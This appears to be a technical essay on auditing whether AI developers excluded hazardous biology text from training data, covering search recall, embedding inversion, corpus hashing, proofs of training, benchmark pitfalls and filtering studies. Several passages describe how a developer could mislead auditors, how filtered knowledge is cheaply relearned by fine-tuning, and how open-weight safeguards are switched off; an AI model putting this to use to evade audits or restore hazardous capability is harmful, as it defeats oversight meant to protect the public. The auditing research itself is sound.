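The search used TF-IDF, which gives a word more weight if it appears often in a document and rarely elsewhere. In its usual form, the weight of word *t* in document *d* is

$$w(t,d)=\text{tf}(t,d)\times\log\frac{N}{n_t}$$

where tf is how often the word appears in the document, *N* is the number of documents and *n*ₜ is the number that contain the word.

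| Search term | Recall | Precision | Part of the corpus flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| "influenza" | 57% | 21% | 0.03% |
| "RSV" | 60% | 11% | 0.03% |
| "subtilis" | 79% | 79% | 0.01% |

OpenMined suggests that "subtilis" did best because people write it in fewer ways. "RSV" is also a common abbreviation for a Bible translation, which may explain some of the false alarms. The recall figures are rough. The table implies that the RSV query returned about 60 documents and that only about ten in the corpus were relevant. If the query found six of those ten, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would run from about 26% to 88%.

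The evaluator could calculate recall only because the project team knew which documents were relevant, which nobody would know in a real audit. EleutherAI concludes in its account of the project that evaluators should measure how well their search works before they run it on data they can't read.

The evaluator also had no proof that their program ran unchanged, that it ran on the promised data, or that the summary was complete. OpenMined leaves this verification to future work. The project was a demonstration between willing partners, so it shows that the procedure is workable but doesn't test it against a developer who wants to hide something.

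The procedure used PySyft, which can run any Python program, so it would also work for an embedding search. The evaluator would have to submit the reference documents or their embeddings with the search, which would show the developer what the evaluator was looking for. The evaluator should therefore submit them only after the developer can no longer change the corpus.

### Sharing embeddings in place of text

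A developer might prefer to give the auditor only embeddings of the corpus, which the auditor could cluster and search on their own computers. But anyone who can run the same embedding model can guess a text, embed it, and revise the guess until its embedding matches the one provided. In 2023, John Morris and colleagues at Cornell University used this kind of method to recover 92% of 32-token texts exactly. Longer passages should be harder to recover, because an embedding of the same size has to represent more text, but 32 tokens is enough for a name and address or a line from a protocol.

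Embeddings also let people check whether the corpus contains a document they already have, by embedding their copy and looking for a match. A developer facing copyright claims may not want to allow this.

The auditor's main problem is that embeddings don't prove what text they came from. A developer could compute them from a cleaned copy of the corpus, so the auditor should choose some documents at random, read them under supervision, and recompute their embeddings.

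### Fingerprinting the corpus before training

A developer can prove that it hasn't changed a corpus by publishing a cryptographic hash of it. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

A Merkle tree lets an auditor check one document without processing the whole corpus, which a single hash of the corpus would require. The developer hashes each document, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. If the developer publishes the root before training, it can later prove that a given document was in the corpus by supplying the hashes that lie beside the path from that document to the root. For 400 million documents, the path has 29 steps, so the proof takes less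 than a kilobyte.

After the developer has published the root, the auditor can draw a random sample, and the developer can't swap out an awkward document. The root reveals almost nothing about the text. However, the hash of a single document lets someone with an identical copy recognise it, so the developer should add a secret random number to each document before hashing it.

A fingerprint proves only that the corpus existed in that form. A developer could publish the fingerprint of a clean corpus and train the model on a different one.

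### Tying the corpus to the model

To show that the released model was trained on the audited corpus, the developer needs a record of the training run that includes the documents in the order the model processed them, the settings and random numbers used, and copies of the model saved along the way. An auditor can start from one saved copy, train it on the documents that come next in the record, and check that the result matches the next copy. The last copy must match the released model.

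Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud introduced the term "proof of training data" in 2023 for any procedure a developer can use to convince someone else which data produced a model. In one of their methods, the developer commits in advance to the random numbers that training will use, so that it can't choose them later to fit a false account. A second method tests whether a saved copy of the model predicts the documents it supposedly just processed unusually well, as models briefly do after training on a text. If it doesn't, the developer's account is suspicious. The second method helps less with undisclosed text, because auditors can only test documents they have.

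Repeating parts of a run also works poorly when the undisclosed text is rare. Suppose the saved copies divide training into 1,000 segments, and the auditor repeats 10 of them at random, which takes about 1% of the original computation. If the developer used undisclosed text in 100 segments, the auditor has about a 65% chance of picking at least one. If only five segments contain such text, the chance is about 5%, and raising it to 95% would require repeating about 450 segments. Small differences in how processors round numbers also prevent an exact match, so the auditor has to allow some tolerance. A few hazardous documents might not change the model enough to exceed it.

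No frontier developer seems to have published such a proof for a released model. Fingerprints and saved copies are still worth keeping, because a developer who discards them can't supply a proof later.

### Later stages and generated text

The chain must start from random weights. If the developer started from an older model trained on unfiltered text, the new model could retain hazardous information from that text even if the audited corpus is clean. The chain must also cover every stage after pretraining, including annealing, training on instructions, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and its weights are adjusted based on the scores.

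Reinforcement learning is harder to document because the model writes much of the text during training. If it has a browser, it may also read web pages that no filter has checked. The developer can't fingerprint this text in advance, but can log and hash it as it appears. For synthetic data, the record should also include the prompts and the name of the model that wrote the text.

A complete record of the documents can still mislead an auditor who doesn't know how the developer used them. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi deliberately trained models on text that their filter had removed, in order to suppress it. Ordinary training changes a model's weights *θ* to reduce its prediction loss *ℓ* on the filtered corpus. After every 50 such steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on removed documents. In simplified form, the two steps are

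$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla \ell_{\text{kept}}(\theta)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\theta\leftarrow\theta+c\,\eta\,\nabla \ell_{\text{removed}}(\theta)$$

where *η* sets the size of an ordinary step and *c* makes the suppression step larger, usually by a factor of five. An auditor who found the removed documents in the training record might conclude that the filter had failed, although the model learned to predict them worse. The developer should record the purpose of each dataset as well as its contents.

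### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, such as the one OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra. In the official template, providers give a general description of their measures against illegal content. They can complete that part without mentioning hazardous biology, because most of it is legal to publish.

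The Act's technical documentation requirements are closer to what an auditor needs. They cover where the data came from and how the provider filtered it, and the European Commission's AI Office can request the documents. But the public doesn't receive them, and neither duty requires the provider to measure the filter's recall or let an outside auditor search the data. A provider who publicly claims to have excluded hazardous text could meet both duties without proving the claim.

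### Reading benchmark scores

An auditor who can't get the training record can still get some evidence by testing the model. A model that never trained on hazardous text should do worse on questions about it. But models can often answer multiple-choice questions without the knowledge the questions are meant to test.

On the original WMDP-Bio benchmark, O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore gave three other models the answer choices without the questions and dropped every question that these models could still answer. This removed 31.81% of the benchmark and left 868 questions.

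On this stricter set, their unfiltered model scored 42.97%, and the model with keyword filtering in both training stages scored 35.37%. With 868 questions, chance would rarely produce a gap of 7.6 points. But the filtered model still scored 10.4 points above guessing, compared with 18 for the unfiltered one, so more than half of the advantage over guessing remained. With the filter that Chen and colleagues chose at Anthropic, about two thirds of the advantage remained.

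Some of the filtered models' remaining performance may be skill at taking tests. O'Brien and colleagues also scored each possible answer separately, so that the model couldn't compare the choices. The filtered models then performed at about the level of chance. An auditor who used only the multiple-choice score would probably overestimate how much the models knew.

Both teams also trained matching models on unfiltered data. Without this comparison, a score of 35% could mean that the filter had worked or that the model was weak at everything. Frontier developers are unlikely to train a second full-sized model just for this purpose. They could train a pair of small models instead, but these may not learn enough for the test to detect a difference.

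A low score can also come from further training after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues took the model trained on unfiltered data and applied circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text. That model then scored lower on the multiple-choice questions than the models trained on filtered data, even though it had learned from the hazardous text.

Further training on harmless text can help tell these cases apart. When the researchers trained the models on Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change. A sudden improvement in those scores after harmless training therefore suggests the model already had the knowledge. This test requires access to the weights, or a developer willing to run it.

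A high score has several innocent explanations too:

- The benchmark's questions and answers may have leaked into the training data.
- The model may have inferred the answers from textbooks and other text that the developer meant to keep.
- It may have learned to recognise likely answers from the way people write them.

O'Brien and colleagues may have come across the last of these by accident. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite hazardous papers with false information, then trained filtered models on the result, hoping to reduce their knowledge further. Instead, the models' scores often went up. The researchers suspect that training on text that resembled biology writing helped the models exploit patterns in the test.

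A benchmark is also too coarse to detect a small amount of remaining hazardous content. Removing about 34.5 million pretraining documents with the keyword filter lowered the score by 7.6 points. If 4,000 hazardous documents remained, as in the invented corpus, their effect on the score would probably be too small to measure. An expected score therefore doesn't confirm that the hazardous content was removed, though a surprising one is a reason to search harder.

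### Filtering errors and larger models

Whether a few missed documents matter depends partly on the size of the model. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford found that document filtering and token removal both had a larger effect on larger models. They measured the effect by how much computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model matched the document-filtered version with about a thirtieth of the computation, and the token-removal version with less than one seven-thousandth.

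They then made the filter worse on purpose by flipping some of its labels at random. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens. If *a* is its accuracy and *r* is the share of labels flipped, the new error rate is

$$1-a(1-r)-r(1-a)$$

When labels are 89% accurate, flipping 5% of them raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. Small increases in this range made filtering much less effective, but further errors mattered less once there were already many. A filter that misses a small share of the hazardous text may therefore lose a larger share of its benefit.

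A developer can compensate by lowering the threshold, which removes more harmless text along with the hazardous text. Rathi and Radford found that this worked better in larger models, which could relearn ordinary subjects from the remaining text. The most aggressive filters still harmed general performance.

They warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter missed. Their experiments used models far smaller than frontier models, so the results don't show whether this would happen, or at what size.

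### Removing viral proteins

Protein models allow a cleaner test because databases record which organism each protein comes from. These models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as other language models learn from words. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Aaron Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their strictest filter removed all known viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the database entries. The loosest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the entries.

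Filtering viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting hidden parts of viral proteins, and the decline was greater in larger models. Performance on other proteins barely changed. In a harder test, the models ranked mutations by how much they would affect a protein, and the researchers measured how well the rankings correlated with laboratory results, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. As model size grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for models trained on unfiltered data but by only 0.071 for models trained without viral proteins.

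The effect of filtering varied widely between viruses, which the averages don't show. For the largest model, filtering lowered the correlation by 0.342 on proteins from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 on proteins from the family that includes influenza, even though the filter had removed both families. An auditor who tested only one of these families could greatly overestimate or underestimate the filter's effect. A test of a text model should likewise report results for each part of the written definition as well as the average.

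Maiwald and colleagues also measured the cost of reversing the filtering. They trained the filtered models further on the removed proteins until the models matched their unfiltered counterparts. The 3-billion-parameter model was the most expensive, taking 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor and costing $47 to $79. This was at most about 0.4% of the pretraining computation, estimated at six operations per parameter for each token. An undisclosed training stage of that size would be easy to hide in a large run's computation, so the chain of saved copies has to extend to the released model.

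Even permitted data restored some of the lost ability. When the researchers trained the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model before the same training. On 16 other viral tests, unrelated to the training data, it closed 33% of the gap. An auditor who saw such an improvement couldn't conclude that the filter had missed viral proteins.

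The team trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and tested prediction, not the ability to cause harm. The cost also does not include finding the data, which is easy for proteins because most protein data is public.

### The cost of teaching the knowledge back

For text, collecting the data may cost more than training on it. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the long fine-tuning attacks in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 in computing time. But O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests, which contain only proxy knowledge, cost more than $200,000 to make. They think a truly hazardous collection could be harder to assemble, because it would take more expertise.

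Glarou and Jaggi tried to raise the training cost as well. They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and counted how much medical text a model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. At about 1 billion parameters, the results were:

| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million |
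| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

Suppression raised the requirement about twentyfold, with little harm to general performance. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of what the model processed in pretraining, and every method eventually failed.

Document filtering failed after 0.10 million tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's study but withstood 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, though the two teams measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the filtered model could predict medical articles as well as the unfiltered one, which may depend heavily on vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer specific questions. An auditor who reports that a model "resists fine-tuning" should therefore state the test, the data and the point at which they would consider the resistance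 broken.

Suppression also makes slow relearning harder to interpret. Slow relearning could mean that the developer excluded the text thoroughly, or that the developer missed some and then suppressed what the model learned from it. Fast relearning is ambiguous too, because the protein models quickly learned material they had never been trained on.

### Can a frontier developer filter precisely enough?

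Removing only text directly about weapons may have little effect on a capable model, because the model can infer a lot from general chemistry and biology. Removing the general text as well would make the model less useful to scientists. A developer might reasonably decide that controls on the finished model, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests, offer more protection with less loss of usefulness.

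That argument is strongest for models that stay on the developer's own servers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch such controls off, so filtering has fewer substitutes for those models. The published evidence is not enough to establish how precise a filter could be for frontier models. O'Brien and colleagues measured a small loss of general knowledge, but they tested fairly small models on textbook-style questions, so the result may not hold for an expert using a much larger model for real research.

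Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer offer a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. They found that the developer could add the missing knowledge back fairly efficiently. A virologist, for example, could register for the fully capable model. The exclusion claim would apply only to the filtered model, and the auditor would need to check that the developer hadn't served or released the wrong one.

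### Hazardous text in the prompt

Even if a developer excluded every hazardous document, a user could still paste one into the prompt. To measure how well a filtered model could use such a document, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers containing proxy knowledge. The models answered the questions once without the abstract and once with it in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract.

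Circuit breaking helped here because it made the models worse at using hazardous text, even when the prompt contained the answer. Combining it with filtering also protected against some attacks that filtering alone did not stop. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models on hazardous papers and then supplied the abstracts, none of the defences worked.

The same weakness matters for a model that can search the web, since it can fetch the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could find the text too, so the model may add little. That is fair for a question answered in a single abstract, but less reassuring if a model can collect scattered papers, explain the difficult parts and help with mistakes. Their test didn't measure any of those abilities.
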